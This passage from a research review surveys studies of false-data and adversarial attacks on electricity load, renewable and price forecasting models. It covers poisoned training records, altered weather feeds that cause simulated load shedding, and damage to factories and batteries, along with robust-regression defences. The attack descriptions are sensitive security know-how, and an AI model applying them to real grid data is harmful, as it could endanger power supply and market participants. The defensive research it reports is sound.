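| 40% | 17.4 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 22.7 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 27.4 | 21.9 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 32.5 | 29.2 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 37.2 | 35.3 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 19.3 |
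| 90% | 42.0 | 41.0 | 37.3 | 39.6 | 32.1 |

The error of ordinary regression is close to the average inflation across all records. When 70 percent of records are inflated by half, the average inflation is 35 percent and the error is 32.5 percent. The robust methods lose almost no accuracy when the data are genuine, and absolute-error regression gives nearly full protection until about half the records are false. Using these methods requires a change in the fitting procedure, but no new equipment or knowledge of which records are false.

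Luo and colleagues tried the same methods on New England data, training on 2013 and 2014 and testing on 2015. They falsified 70 percent of the training records, lowering them by an average of 30 percent. For the region as a whole, the error was 19.1 percent with ordinary regression, 9.4 percent with absolute-error regression and 4.9 percent with the weighted model.

### The self-scaled model of 2025

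Absolute-error regression is slow on large data sets, and a very wrong record still affects the fit as much as a good one. Some methods remove suspicious records, but they start from a first fit that the false records may already have distorted, so they can remove genuine records by mistake, an error called swamping. Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, proposed a method to avoid both problems.

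Their model adds an unknown *z* for each record, the part of its residual to treat as false. Ideally the fit would use as few nonzero values of *z* as possible, but counting them makes the calculation very hard. An older shortcut charges for the size of *z*, which lets the largest falsehoods distort the result. Song and Wang divide *z* by the record's own residual, which gives this cost for each record:

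½(*r* − *z*)² + *δ* × |*z*| ÷ |*r*|

If nearly all of the residual is treated as false, the ratio is close to 1 and the penalty is close to *δ*, whether the record is wrong by 100 MW or 10,000 MW. This is the self-scaling in the title. The best choice of *z* is zero when the residual is no larger than the square root of *δ*, and *r* − *δ*/*r* when it is larger.

With *δ* = 400, the threshold is 20, as in the Huber example. A record 100 away from the fit has *z* = 96, which leaves a residual of 4. A record 25 away has *z* = 9, which leaves 16. Records just over the threshold, which may well be genuine, therefore keep most of their residual. The loss for the record 100 away is 5,000 under squared error, 1,800 under the Huber loss and 392 here, where it can never exceed 400. The record's influence on the fit also shrinks towards zero as it gets further away. For the ten readings, the fit is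 100.02.

In simulations, the method generally tolerated a larger share of false records than the nine other methods tested, and it ran much faster than those based on absolute error. Its lead was greatest in models with few inputs. Every method became less robust as the number of inputs grew, which matters for load models with hundreds of inputs.

Song and Wang tested load forecasting with 285 inputs and the same New England years as Luo and colleagues. They fitted the model in two stages, first with a smaller set of combined inputs that carry most of the variation, then with all the inputs, starting from the first result. On genuine data the error averaged about 4 percent across ten load series and was 3.3 percent for the whole region, almost the same as with ordinary regression. They then falsified up to 80 percent of the training records, upwards or downwards, and concluded that the method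 made the forecast substantially more robust. They plotted these results without stating the errors, so it is hard to say how much the method improves on the 2022 model. In the simulations they also assumed that the normal size of an error was known, and set *δ* from it. A utility would have to estimate that size from records that might be corrupted.

### When robust fitting fails

A robust method finds false records by how they differ from the rest. If six of the ten readings are 200 and four are 100, the median is 200, and nothing in the readings shows which group is genuine. The 2022 model worked with more than half of its records false because the false values were widely scattered, while the genuine ones were close together. When Luo and colleagues made the false values more alike, with 70 percent of the records still false, all five methods had errors between 28 and 32 percent.

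The direction of false readings matters as much as their number. Suppose four of ten readings are a genuine 100, three are falsified to 150 and three to 50. The mean and the median are both still 100. If all six false readings are 150, the median is 150. Luo and colleagues found the same effect in load data with 70 percent of the records false. When upward and downward changes were equally common, ordinary regression had a forecast error of 6.9 percent and absolute-error regression 5.6 percent. When every change was upward, the errors were 60 and 49 percent, and even the weighted model's error reached 27 percent.

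Song and Wang's theory assumes that only some records are false and that their errors are larger than any ordinary one. Neither assumption holds if every record is somewhat too high. When Luo and colleagues raised every record, by an average of 10 percent, the five methods had errors between 8.3 and 8.9 percent, and robust fitting gave almost no improvement. An average increase of 2.5 percent slightly improved every method's forecast, probably because actual load in 2007 was a little higher than the models predicted. Monitoring forecast accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed the false records.

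Robust fitting also needs a model that describes genuine demand well, because a false record does not stand out when ordinary residuals are large. In one of the competition's 20 zones, the standard model's error exceeded 130 percent even with genuine data.

Some unusual records are genuine. Demand in a once-a-decade heat wave may lie far from the fitted value, and a robust method will then reduce that record's weight as if it were falsified. The resulting loss of accuracy would hardly change the yearly averages in these studies because such hours are few, but operators have the least spare capacity in those hours.

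## Altered weather inputs and their effect on dispatch, 2018 to 2024

Robust regression limits the damage from false training records but offers little protection against false data that arrive after training, such as a wrong temperature forecast for tomorrow. In 2018 researchers began to test how far such data could distort the forecasts of a model trained correctly on genuine records.

Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, tested two neural networks. One classified voltage signals as normal or as one of three kinds of disturbance, and altering the signals cut its accuracy from 97.5 to 67.5 percent. The other forecast the electricity use of a simulated 12-storey office building in Seattle from its temperature settings, occupancy and other readings. Over a test week, its mean absolute percentage error was 5.3 percent with genuine inputs and between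 25.9 and 55.4 percent with altered ones. The assumed attacker could change some of the inputs and had enough data to train a similar model, but no access to the real one.

The second test altered readings from the building itself, so a real attacker would have to get into its control system. One building's load also has little effect on a grid. The study tested no remedy, and noted that existing defences came mostly from image recognition and might not suit grid data, whose values have a physical meaning.

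### False temperatures in Swiss load forecasts

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, moved from forecasting one building's load to forecasting a whole country's. A grid operator keeps its model and load records on its own systems but often gets weather forecasts from an outside service. They therefore assumed that only the temperatures from that service were false, and that the past load, calendar and other weather information were genuine.

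The researchers used hourly Swiss load from January 2015 to May 2017, with day-ahead weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel, and kept a fifth of the data for testing. They trained three neural networks: a feed-forward network, which takes in all the recent hours at once; a recurrent network, which takes them in one at a time and carries a summary forward; and a long short-term memory network, which is a type of recurrent network.

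The attacker knew the type of model but not its weights. In one version of the test, the attacker had past data to train a substitute model. In the other, the attacker could send the real model a limited number of inputs and see its forecasts, as a customer of a commercial forecasting service might. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error when the false temperatures were within a few degrees Fahrenheit of the true ones.

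| Model | Genuine temperatures | False temperatures, attacker has past data | False temperatures, attacker can query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| Recurrent | 1.6 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| Long short-term memory | 1.5 | 9.0 | 11.9 |

The error grew six- to eightfold. The results for an attacker with past data are probably a best case for the attacker, because the substitute model was trained on the same records as the real one. Chen and colleagues note that a smaller or different set of records could make the attack less effective.

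They then fed the forecasts into a simulated power system with seven plants totaling 11,900 MW and no transmission limits. Swiss load in the data was mostly between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. The simulated operator used the load forecast to choose plants a day ahead, kept a spinning reserve of 3 percent of that forecast, and then dispatched the chosen plants to meet the actual load. If the plants could not meet it, the operator cut off some customers (load shedding).

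Forecasts that were too high raised costs. Over three weeks of tests, small alterations to the weather inputs added little, mostly the cost of starting extra plants. Larger alterations sometimes changed the whole schedule, and on some days they added four or five times the cost of a normal hour (about $72,000), or about a fifth of a normal day's cost.

Forecasts that were too low did more harm. Over 70 days of tests, the operator had to shed load on 19 to 22 days, and on 60 to 63 days the scheduled plants could not raise their output fast enough to follow the load. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW plant off, and around midday the load was more than 1,000 MW above the forecast.

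*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) added transmission lines to the simulation. It used the Swiss data and the recurrent network on standard test grids of 14 and 118 buses. Both grids had more than 1.5 times the capacity needed at the yearly peak, and the operator shed no load when the forecasts were genuine. Load was forecast for individual places on the grid, and the attacker could falsify the temperatures used for some of these forecasts.

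In the worst case, where the attacker knew the layout of the 14-bus grid, the operator shed load on more than 100 of 122 test days. A false forecast for a single place was enough to cause load shedding on more than 40 days. An attacker who did not know the layout had to falsify more forecasts to do the same damage. For the 118-bus grid, the paper describes only one day, on which false forecasts for five or ten places led to overloaded lines and load shedding. This shows that such an outcome is possible on a larger grid, but not how often it would happen. Each place is also a much smaller part of the 118-bus grid than of the 14-bus grid, so the single-place result probably overstates the danger to a large grid.

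Neither 2019 paper tested a remedy. Both recommended anomaly detection and robust statistics.

### Why ordinary weather errors do less damage

Weather forecasts are often wrong by a few degrees, but this makes load forecasts only slightly less accurate. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) describes a test in which random errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C, typical of day-ahead weather forecasts, increased the error of a California load forecast by less than 10 percent, so an error of 3 percent would have risen to less than 3.3 percent. The false Swiss temperatures were off by about as much, but they multiplied the error by six or more. The two studies used different models and data, so the comparison is rough.

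Random errors in weather inputs largely cancel out, so they move a load forecast much less than errors of the same size chosen by an attacker. Suppose a model takes in 100 temperatures, for several cities over many hours, and a small error in any one of them moves the forecast by 10 MW. Random errors push the forecast in both directions and typically move it by about 100 MW in total. If an attacker chooses every error to push the same way, the total is 1,000 MW. The ratio between these totals is the square root of the number of inputs, so with 10,000 inputs the chosen errors would move the forecast 100 times as far as random ones.

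The size of the Swiss errors also suggests that the networks had learned more than how customers react to weather. In the made-up regression in the first section, an error of 2 °C moves a 30,000 MW forecast by 600 MW, or 2 percent, but the Swiss forecasts moved by around 10 percent. A network can respond strongly to temperature patterns absent from its training data, because training corrects only the errors the network makes on that data. The usual accuracy test doesn't detect this, since it also uses genuine weather.

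### The Vanderbilt and NIST test environment

With partial funding from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), researchers at Vanderbilt University built software to look for this weakness while a forecasting system is still being designed, when changes are cheap. Zhou, Li and colleagues simulated a local distribution network with 109 homes and businesses, including their air conditioners, water heaters and pool pumps, in *Evaluating Resilience of Grid Load Predictions under Stealthy Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A long short-term memory network forecast the next hour's total load from the past 24 hours of meter readings and temperatures.

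Here the attacker falsified meter readings rather than temperatures. The attacker could alter a limited share of the meters by a limited amount, but knew everything about the forecasting model and about a second network that flagged suspicious meters by trying to reconstruct their readings. Some detectors built for state estimation work the same way.

The checking network missed only 2 percent of the meters with random noise, but it missed 98 percent of those the researchers had altered deliberately. At worst, the forecast's mean squared error rose about eightfold, from 0.126 to 1.025, so the typical error nearly tripled. When the system discarded the readings of every flagged meter, the highest error was still 0.990. A utility that had tested the check only with random noise would therefore have trusted it far too much. But the attacker had complete knowledge of both networks, which makes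 this a worst case, and all the data came from one simulated summer.

*Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability* (Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues, 2020) describes the Testbed for Simulation-based Evaluation of Resilience (TeSER), which grew out of this work. TeSER combines a simulator of distribution networks, a tool for designing neural networks and a web platform where several people can work on the same model. It is designed to measure how well load forecasting models withstand false data that an attacker has tried to hide. It measures the effect on the forecast, but not on which plants run or whether customers lose power.

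### Wind and solar forecasts

Operators schedule their other plants to meet net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, so a false wind or solar forecast can do the same harm as a false load forecast. If an operator expects 5,000 MW of wind power and gets 3,000 MW, it is 2,000 MW short, just as if demand had been 2,000 MW higher than forecast.

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, compared two kinds of model. The first predicted the output of a single wind farm from a short series of wind speeds, and they trained a separate copy for each of ten Australian farms. The second predicted the total output of Germany's wind turbines from weather maps of 100 by 85 points. They assumed an attacker who had full knowledge of the model but could alter only the wind speeds, and they limited the alterations to amounts that would change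 a common turbine's output by no more than 10 percent of its rating.

The false wind speeds raised the forecast error for the single farms from 12.9 to 15.3 percent of installed capacity. For Germany, the error rose from 5.2 to 46.2 percent. On the 63.9 GW that Germany had installed in 2021, that would be a rise from about 3 GW to about 30 GW. Random noise of the same size made almost no difference to either model.

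The small farm models held up well, but the large national model failed. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the cause is the number of inputs, which is consistent with how errors add up when they push the forecast in the same direction. When they made much larger changes to a farm's wind speeds, the forecast changed roughly as a real turbine's output would in that wind. Adversarial training cut the German forecast's error under attack to 7.8 percent but made the forecast slightly less accurate on ordinary days.

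The results for solar power are mixed. Ruan and colleagues, in *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting*, altered weather data from an outside service. A review, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), reports that this more than tripled the average error of a solar forecast and cost over $700 every ten minutes. *Analysis of False Data Injection Impact on AI based Solar Photovoltaic Power* (2021) reports that a simple neural network stayed accurate on data with added noise. The Swiss, Vanderbilt and German results all suggest that a model that withstands noise may still fail against deliberate changes.

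A false load forecast can also cost more when wind supplies a larger share of power. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used load and generation data from Texas and assumed that the attacker knew the load forecasting model and could slightly alter past loads and temperatures. The attack raised generation cost 17 percent over three months, and 23 percent with wind's share raised to more than 40 percent. Cost barely changed in most hours and fell in a few. The largest increases came mainly between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m., when demand was highest and the last plants to start were the most expensive.

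The proposed remedy was a battery, which can store the surplus after a forecast that was too high and release it after one that was too low. It helped most when the two kinds of error alternated, because a long run of errors in the same direction leaves a battery either full or empty. The simulation ignored transmission limits and treated most surplus power as waste, though a real operator would turn some plants down or export the power.

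### From a wrong forecast to a blackout

The simulations calculated how false inputs change a forecast, which plants the operator then schedules, and whether those plants can meet the real load. An attack would harm a real grid only if the attacker also had access to the data feed, the operator relied on a single source of weather data, nobody noticed the odd forecast, the reserve was too small, and nobody corrected the schedule in time. The 2019 papers modelled the reserve and assumed the other four conditions.

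Chen and colleagues argued that outside temperature data are easier to falsify than the meter readings used in state estimation, and later work repeated the argument. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), which examines how false load forecasts could disrupt the restoration of supply after an outage, also assumes false weather data for the same reason. The argument is plausible because the data cross networks that the utility does not control, but none of these studies tested it by examining the security of a real weather service. Besides access to the weather data, the attacker needs suitable past data or a way to query the model, and an operator that runs its model in-house has no reason to let outsiders query it.

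*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) criticizes earlier studies of renewable energy for assuming that an attacker could directly change forecasts or generation records. It examines false weather observations instead and finds that they can change an AI weather model's extreme-weather forecasts. A utility could therefore receive a wrong forecast even if nobody had tampered with it in transit.

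The Swiss models took their temperatures from a single service. Zhang and colleagues object that a change to only one kind of data is easy to notice, especially in weather forecasts, which are usually public. Anyone can compare them with another forecast for the same city. Averaging temperatures from three suppliers would also cut an alteration to one of them to a third of its size. Averaging protects less if the suppliers all start from the same false observations. Suppliers also disagree by a degree or two on most days, so one small difference does not prove that the data was altered.

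Chen and colleagues argued that the altered temperatures looked much like the genuine ones and might pass an operator's inspection, but they did not test whether the resulting load forecast would pass too. An error of 1,000 MW in a load of 8,000 MW is more than 12 percent, and an experienced forecaster might well question it after comparing the forecast with a similar day the week before. Heinrich and colleagues note that an attack on wind forecasts that simply makes the error as large as possible may also produce an obviously wrong forecast. But they found that false inputs could push the German forecast towards a pattern they chose, so the error need not look absurd.

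Operators can override a model's forecast. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) gives the example of an operator who lowers the forecast after a hurricane because part of the grid is disconnected. Human review is least reliable in unusual weather, when the forecaster has no similar day for comparison and a strange forecast may be right.

The simulated operators kept 3 percent of forecast load as spinning reserve, or 240 MW for a load of 8,000 MW. This was far less than the errors the false temperatures caused. The operators shed load on fewer than a third of the Swiss test days, probably because an operator that needs 100 MW more has to start a whole plant and then has capacity to spare.

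New York's spinning reserve is also only 2 to 3 percent of its load on a peak day. But its thirty-minute reserve, which had no equivalent in the simulations, is 8 to 11 percent of peak load and would have covered many of the false forecasts, though not all. Reserve based on past forecast errors can also be too small. The Texas simulation in *Integrating Conductor Health into Dynamic Line Rating and Unit Commitment* (2025) holds 5 GW to cover 95 percent of the wind forecast errors seen in 2022, but an attacker would not be limited to errors of that size.

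The simulated operator scheduled its plants a day ahead and could not add others as real time approached. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025) describes a similar two-step process, in which a second calculation close to delivery uses newer information on demand and renewable output but keeps the plants already scheduled. Real operators also update the schedule in the hours between, while there is still time to start more plants or arrange imports. The Swiss simulation had no imports and took its plants from a textbook, whereas Switzerland gets more than half its electricity from hydropower, much of which can start in minutes.

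False temperatures also matter less as forecasts are corrected closer to real time, because a forecast for the next hour or two depends mostly on the latest load readings. To keep distorting the forecast, the attacker would have to falsify those readings too, and would again face the difficulty of gaining access to the utility's own meters.

The five conditions tend to occur together. On the hottest day of a summer, reserve is short, the spare plants are already running, neighbouring grids have little to sell, and a very high or oddly low forecast is harder to judge. If the conditions were independent and each held half the time, all five would hold together about 3 percent of the time. An operator would easily correct a false forecast in April, but the same forecast could lead to load shedding in a July heat wave. The 2019 papers ran the same test on every day and did not separate the days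 when the grid was already under strain.

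## Price forecasts and the decisions made from them, 2020 to 2026

Grid operators publish their load forecasts, and price forecasters use them as inputs. A false load forecast can therefore also mislead a battery owner or a factory with no connection to any control room. In Europe these companies plan before the main noon auction, which sets prices for the next day. The auction set a price for each hour until September 2025 and has set one for each quarter-hour since then.

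### From a load forecast to a price forecast

Hirth (2026), in *Have wind and solar energy increased electricity price volatility?*, describes prices with a simple formula:

price = a + b × net load

Here b is how much the price rises for each extra gigawatt of net load, and both a and b rise with the cost of fuel and carbon permits. Suppose a is €20 per MWh and b is €1.50. If bidders expect 60 GW of load, 15 GW of wind power and 5 GW of solar power, net load is 40 GW and the price is €80. A load forecast that is 3 GW too high, or a wind or solar forecast that is 3 GW too low, raises the expected price to €84.50.

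As with weather inputs, ordinary errors in the load, wind and solar forecasts partly cancel, while errors that all push the price the same way add up. With typical errors of 1 GW for load and 2 GW each for wind and solar, the price would usually move by about €4.50 if the errors were ordinary and €7.50 if they all pushed the same way. The effect is larger when supply is short, because the last plants to start are much more expensive than the rest. In the invented market in the first section, an extra 900 MW raised the price from $70 to $180.

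Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, forecast prices with a regression much like the load regression described earlier. It has a separate equation for each hour of the day, with 17 coefficients. Seven are for the days of the week. The others apply to the prices one, two, three and seven days earlier, the previous day's lowest and highest prices, the prices of coal and gas, the load forecast, and the forecast of wind and solar output. The coefficient on the load forecast corresponds to b in Hirth's formula. If it is €1.50 per GW, a 3 GW error in the load forecast changes the price forecast by €4.50.

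The load, wind and solar forecasts in this model come from the grid operators, and anyone can download them from the transparency platform of ENTSO-E, the operators' European association. Möbius, Watermeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts*, note that the platform's load forecasts are known to be biased. They corrected the forecasts with a simple model that needs only the forecasts' history, which reduced the errors of their price model, especially when prices were high and supply was tight. *A hybrid model for day-ahead electricity price forecasting* (2023) reports cutting the average error of the operators' load forecasts by 27 percent.

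A price regression can partly compensate for a bias throughout its training data. If the published load forecast had always been 2 GW too low, the fitted constants would be €3 higher to make up for it. But a false value that first appears after training has its full effect on the price forecast.

### Why this research started later

Price forecasting is a younger field than load forecasting. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) dates it to the early 1990s, when countries began to open their electricity markets to competition. Before that there were few market prices to forecast, while utilities already had to predict demand. Research on false data in forecasting also began with load, and the first tests on load forecasting models date from 2018. The work from 2010 on false meter readings and market prices concerned the price itself, not forecasts of it. In *Adversarial Data in Demand Side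 Management* (2023), Cramer wrote that there were no studies of such attacks on neural networks that forecast prices.

The smaller direct risk to the grid probably matters too. Companies also keep their price models and production plans private, so researchers have to make up the forecast user as well as the attack.

### Factories that follow the price

In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) simulated factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap, a practice called demand response. Their price model was a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns across neighbouring hours and inputs. It predicted all 24 prices of the next day at once from the previous day's prices and published forecasts of load, solar power, and onshore and offshore wind. They trained it on German data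 for 2023 and 2024, keeping November 2024 for testing. They assumed an attacker who knew the price model completely and could alter its inputs.

The main simulated factory normally uses 1 MW. It can halve its output, store three hours' worth of its product, and change its output quickly. Each day it must make the same total amount and end with as much in storage as it had at the start. A program chose the cheapest production plan for the forecast prices, and Kortmann and Cramer then calculated what that plan would have cost at the actual prices. They repeated the test for factories with 5 to 50 percent more capacity than they normally need, since spare capacity lets a factory produce more when electricity is cheap.

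With genuine data, flexible operation saved 3.2 percent of the month's electricity cost at the least flexible factory and 8.3 percent at the most flexible, compared with running at constant output. When the changes to the inputs were small enough that a person might not notice them, each factory kept about 90 percent of its savings, though the more flexible factories lost more money.

Kortmann and Cramer then set up the simulation to resemble four real types of plant that use electricity to drive chemical reactions. The table shows their November 2024 results for the tests that did the most financial harm.

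| Plant | Normal power (MW) | Saving from flexible operation | Extra cost, small changes to the inputs | Extra cost, large and obvious changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 15 | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | 2.3 | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | 90 | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | 100 | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

With the small changes, the four plants kept between 93 and 96 percent of their savings. The hydrogen plant lost €40,900, less than 0.6 percent of its €7.3 million electricity bill. Only the large changes did serious damage. Under them, the aluminium plant would have paid €96,500 more than if it had ignored prices and run at constant output.

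Flexible operation saved more in summer than in winter. The summer savings remained even under the largest changes to the inputs, while the same changes reduced winter savings to around zero. Solar power keeps midday prices reliably low in summer, and false inputs could not easily reverse that pattern in the forecast. The headline figures come from November, so they probably understate how well flexible operation holds up over a whole year.

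The 90 percent figure is an estimate for the cases Kortmann and Cramer tested, and a real loss could be higher or lower. An attacker who did not know the price model would probably do less damage than the simulated one, but Kortmann and Cramer expect that changes better matched to a factory's production plan could cost the factory more. They judged by eye which changes a person might miss, and did not test this on people who work with the data. They recommend automatic checks for unusual inputs but did not test any remedy.

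### The order of the hours

Kortmann and Cramer tested two kinds of false price forecasts on simulated factories. The first kind tended to be too high or too low for the whole day. The second kept the daily average about right but tended to swap the cheap and expensive hours. The first kind was two to three times as far from the original forecast as the second, yet it cost the factories much less. With the largest changes, the main simulated factories still kept more than 70 percent of their savings under the first kind but lost nearly all of them under the second.

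For example, suppose the actual prices in three hours are €40, €60 and €80, and a factory has to choose one of those hours for a task that uses 1 MWh.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Average error | Hour chosen | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | €40 | €60 | €80 | | | |
| Forecast A | €70 | €90 | €110 | €30 | 1 | €40 |
| Forecast B | €62 | €60 | €58 | €14.70 | 3 | €80 |

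Suppose a factory uses a price forecast to choose the cheapest hour to run. If the forecast is €30 too high for every hour, the factory still chooses the cheapest hour and loses no money from the error. Another forecast with half the average error could lead it to run in the most expensive hour.

The factory's plan also changes in jumps as the forecast gets worse. If the forecast for hour 1 rose from €40 to €59, the factory would still choose that hour, but at €61 it would switch to hour 2. This resembles the 2012 finding that a false estimate of the grid's state changes prices only when it adds a line to the list of congested lines or removes one. A full day's plan has many more such switching points, and a flexible factory has more of them than a rigid one. When the changes to the inputs were largest, about 45 percent of the variables that define the production plan switched at the most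 flexible factory, compared with 5 percent at the least flexible.

Forecast A can be more harmful for a different user. Suppose a gas plant costs €75 per MWh to run and its operator uses the forecast to decide whether to start it. Under forecast A, the operator expects a profit in hour 2, runs the plant, and loses €15 per MWh. Under forecast B, the operator keeps the plant off all day and misses a profit of €5 in hour 3. An evaluator therefore has to know what decision the forecast is for before judging how much harm an error does.

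### Batteries

A battery's trading income comes entirely from price differences. Cramer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage*, simulated a 1,200 kWh battery trading on the day-ahead market on every day of 2019. The price forecasts came from either of two neural networks or from a regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero. Here the attacker did not know the models, but knew which published net load forecasts the company operating the battery used, could alter them before they reached the company, and could see its trades.

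The battery's profits fell as the changes to the inputs grew. With the neural networks, they fell quickly and turned into losses. With the regression, they started considerably lower but fell much more slowly. Cramer attributes the slower fall to the regression's small coefficients, which make its forecast depend mostly on a constant that false inputs cannot change, and notes a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On 1 July 2019, the battery with genuine data charged between midnight and 4 a.m. and sold from 5 to 7 a.m., when prices peaked. With altered data, it was charging between 6 and 7 a.m., during the peak.

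The conference abstract from 2023 compared a battery with a chlorine plant and reported considerable losses, particularly for the battery. Trading costs help explain this. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, assume that a battery loses 2 percent of the energy when charging and 3 percent when discharging, and that operating costs are €11.63 for every megawatt-hour charged or discharged. With these figures, a battery that buys at €40 and sells at €80 earns about €13.50 per MWh of capacity. If a false forecast makes it buy at €80 and sell at €40, it loses about €66, roughly what it earns from five correct trades. A factory that makes the same mistake overpays for the electricity used by the production it moved, but it needed that electricity anyway.

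The 2024 result is hard to compare with the 90 percent for factories, because Cramer set no limit on how large a change a person would overlook. The attack also assumes access that is hard to get. Bids in the European day-ahead auction are sealed, so an outsider would have to read the company's communication with the exchange to learn what it bought and sold.

### Judging a forecast by its use

Researchers had questioned the usual accuracy measures before anyone tested false data. The most common are the mean absolute error, the average size of the error in euros, and the root mean square error, which squares the errors before averaging them and so gives large ones more weight. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) recommends measures like the mean absolute error because the costs and profits of most electricity trading rise in proportion to the price. In the three-hour example,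 however, the forecast with the lower mean absolute error led to the worse decision.

To measure how common the problem is, Maciejowska and her co-authors made 192 forecasts of German prices from 2020 to 2024, using regressions and neural networks with different settings, and calculated what two simulated 3 MWh batteries would have earned with each. Profit was only weakly related to both usual measures, and more closely related to measures of how well the forecast followed the shape of the day's prices. One measure of shape is the correlation between forecast and actual prices, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and −1 when they move in exactly opposite directions. In the three-hour example it is 1 for forecast A and −1 for forecast B.

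*Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) reports a similar result for the German market, where models with smaller errors did not tend to earn more. In Spain and New England, there was some relation between smaller errors and higher earnings, but only the most accurate models earned more than the benchmark.

*Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) found that ranking forecasts by trading profit alone can also mislead. In one popular test, the battery's bids carry price limits taken from the forecaster's range of likely prices. A forecaster who exaggerates that range gets more bids accepted, and can earn more than one whose forecast is exactly right. In the paper's own simulation of a 10 MWh battery in Germany, the most accurate models earned the most when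 the battery only maximized its expected profit. When the battery also tried to avoid large losses, a less accurate model earned the most at two of the three levels of caution. That model had underestimated the risk, and its losses exceeded the predicted limit more often than they should have.

A study of false data should report the changes in both average error and profit. The change in average error can be compared across studies but may be nearly unrelated to the damage. The change in profit is closer to what the company cares about, but it depends on the trading rule the researchers chose.

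A forecast can also give a range for the profit itself. Weron and Maciejowska added the model's past errors to each day's price forecast to produce many possible versions of the next day's prices, then calculated a battery's profit under each one. The owner can then skip trading on days when the likely profit is too small for the risk. In German and Spanish data for 2022 to 2024, the best version of this method brought higher profits and smaller losses on bad days. Weron and Maciejowska did not test the method on false data. Because the range comes from past errors, it would not automatically widen on a day when somebody had altered the inputs.

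### Local markets

Some recent studies cover small markets where neighbours trade power with one another. In these studies the false data are usually the prices or quantities themselves, not the inputs to a price forecast. *VAE-GAN Based Price Manipulation in Coordinated Local Energy Markets* (2025) examines households that respond to false price signals. The false prices left every group worse off. Households without their own equipment fared worst, and their losses roughly doubled, from about €14 to €28. One group with batteries went from a profit of €0.69 to a loss of €7.51. Households with both solar panels and batteries still made money and hardly changed their behaviour.

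*Byzantine-Resilient Distributed P2P Energy Trading via Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports a much smaller effect from false readings of power flows. They changed the power passing through the local substation by just over 1 percent, because the physics of the network limits how far false readings can differ from the other measurements. The paper adds that false figures for the amounts traded could do substantially more harm. In *Adversarial attacks in demand-side electricity markets*, Melendez and Matamala-Aguayo (2025) consider a market participant who alters the data that other participants rely on, and find that this could seriously harm the others' operations. A competitor has a clearer motive than most outsiders, though it would also risk prosecution for market manipulation.

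### Many companies, one forecast

The battery and factory studies above simulate one company at a time and assume that its trades do not affect the price. Hirsch and Ziel point out that this assumption would no longer hold for much larger batteries. Many small companies that act alike could move the price as one large company would, and they often use the same data. Three of the research teams in this section took their load, wind and solar forecasts from the ENTSO-E platform, and Maciejowska and colleagues note that many firms rely on forecasts from outside suppliers and cannot change how they are made. Nobody appears to have published a test of what happens when many firms rely on the same false forecast.

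Hirth's formula suggests that a false load forecast would move the auction price if most bidders believed it, whereas a false forecast sent to a single company leaves the auction price unchanged and makes that company's price forecast wrong. Because the bids would move the price, the bidders' price forecasts would look accurate at noon. The loss would come later, when the real load became clear and the price changed in trading between the auction and delivery.

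The effect on the grid is also uncertain. If companies all moved production to the same hour, they would add load and raise the price in that hour, which would reduce their savings. However, they would have bought the power a day ahead, so the schedule would include their purchases, unlike a surge from hijacked devices. Batteries might make things better or worse. Li and colleagues proposed using a battery to make up for the error in a false load forecast, but a commercial battery that plans its trades from the same forecast might be charging when the grid is short of power.

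Several simpler cases are also untested. Kortmann and Cramer's factories could not change their plans after the noon auction, but a real company in Germany can keep trading until 30 minutes before delivery and might recover part of its loss if it noticed the error in time. None of these studies of price models corrupted the training data, so the effect of data poisoning on price forecasts is unknown, although researchers have measured it for load forecasts since 2018. The studies also did not cover the decisions of generators, for which an error that raises every price could matter more than it does for a factory. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), by a task force of the engineering society IEEE, devotes a chapter to price forecasting and suggests using a forecast's own range of likely prices to flag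 corrupted inputs.

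## Detecting, repairing and withstanding false inputs, 2020 to 2026

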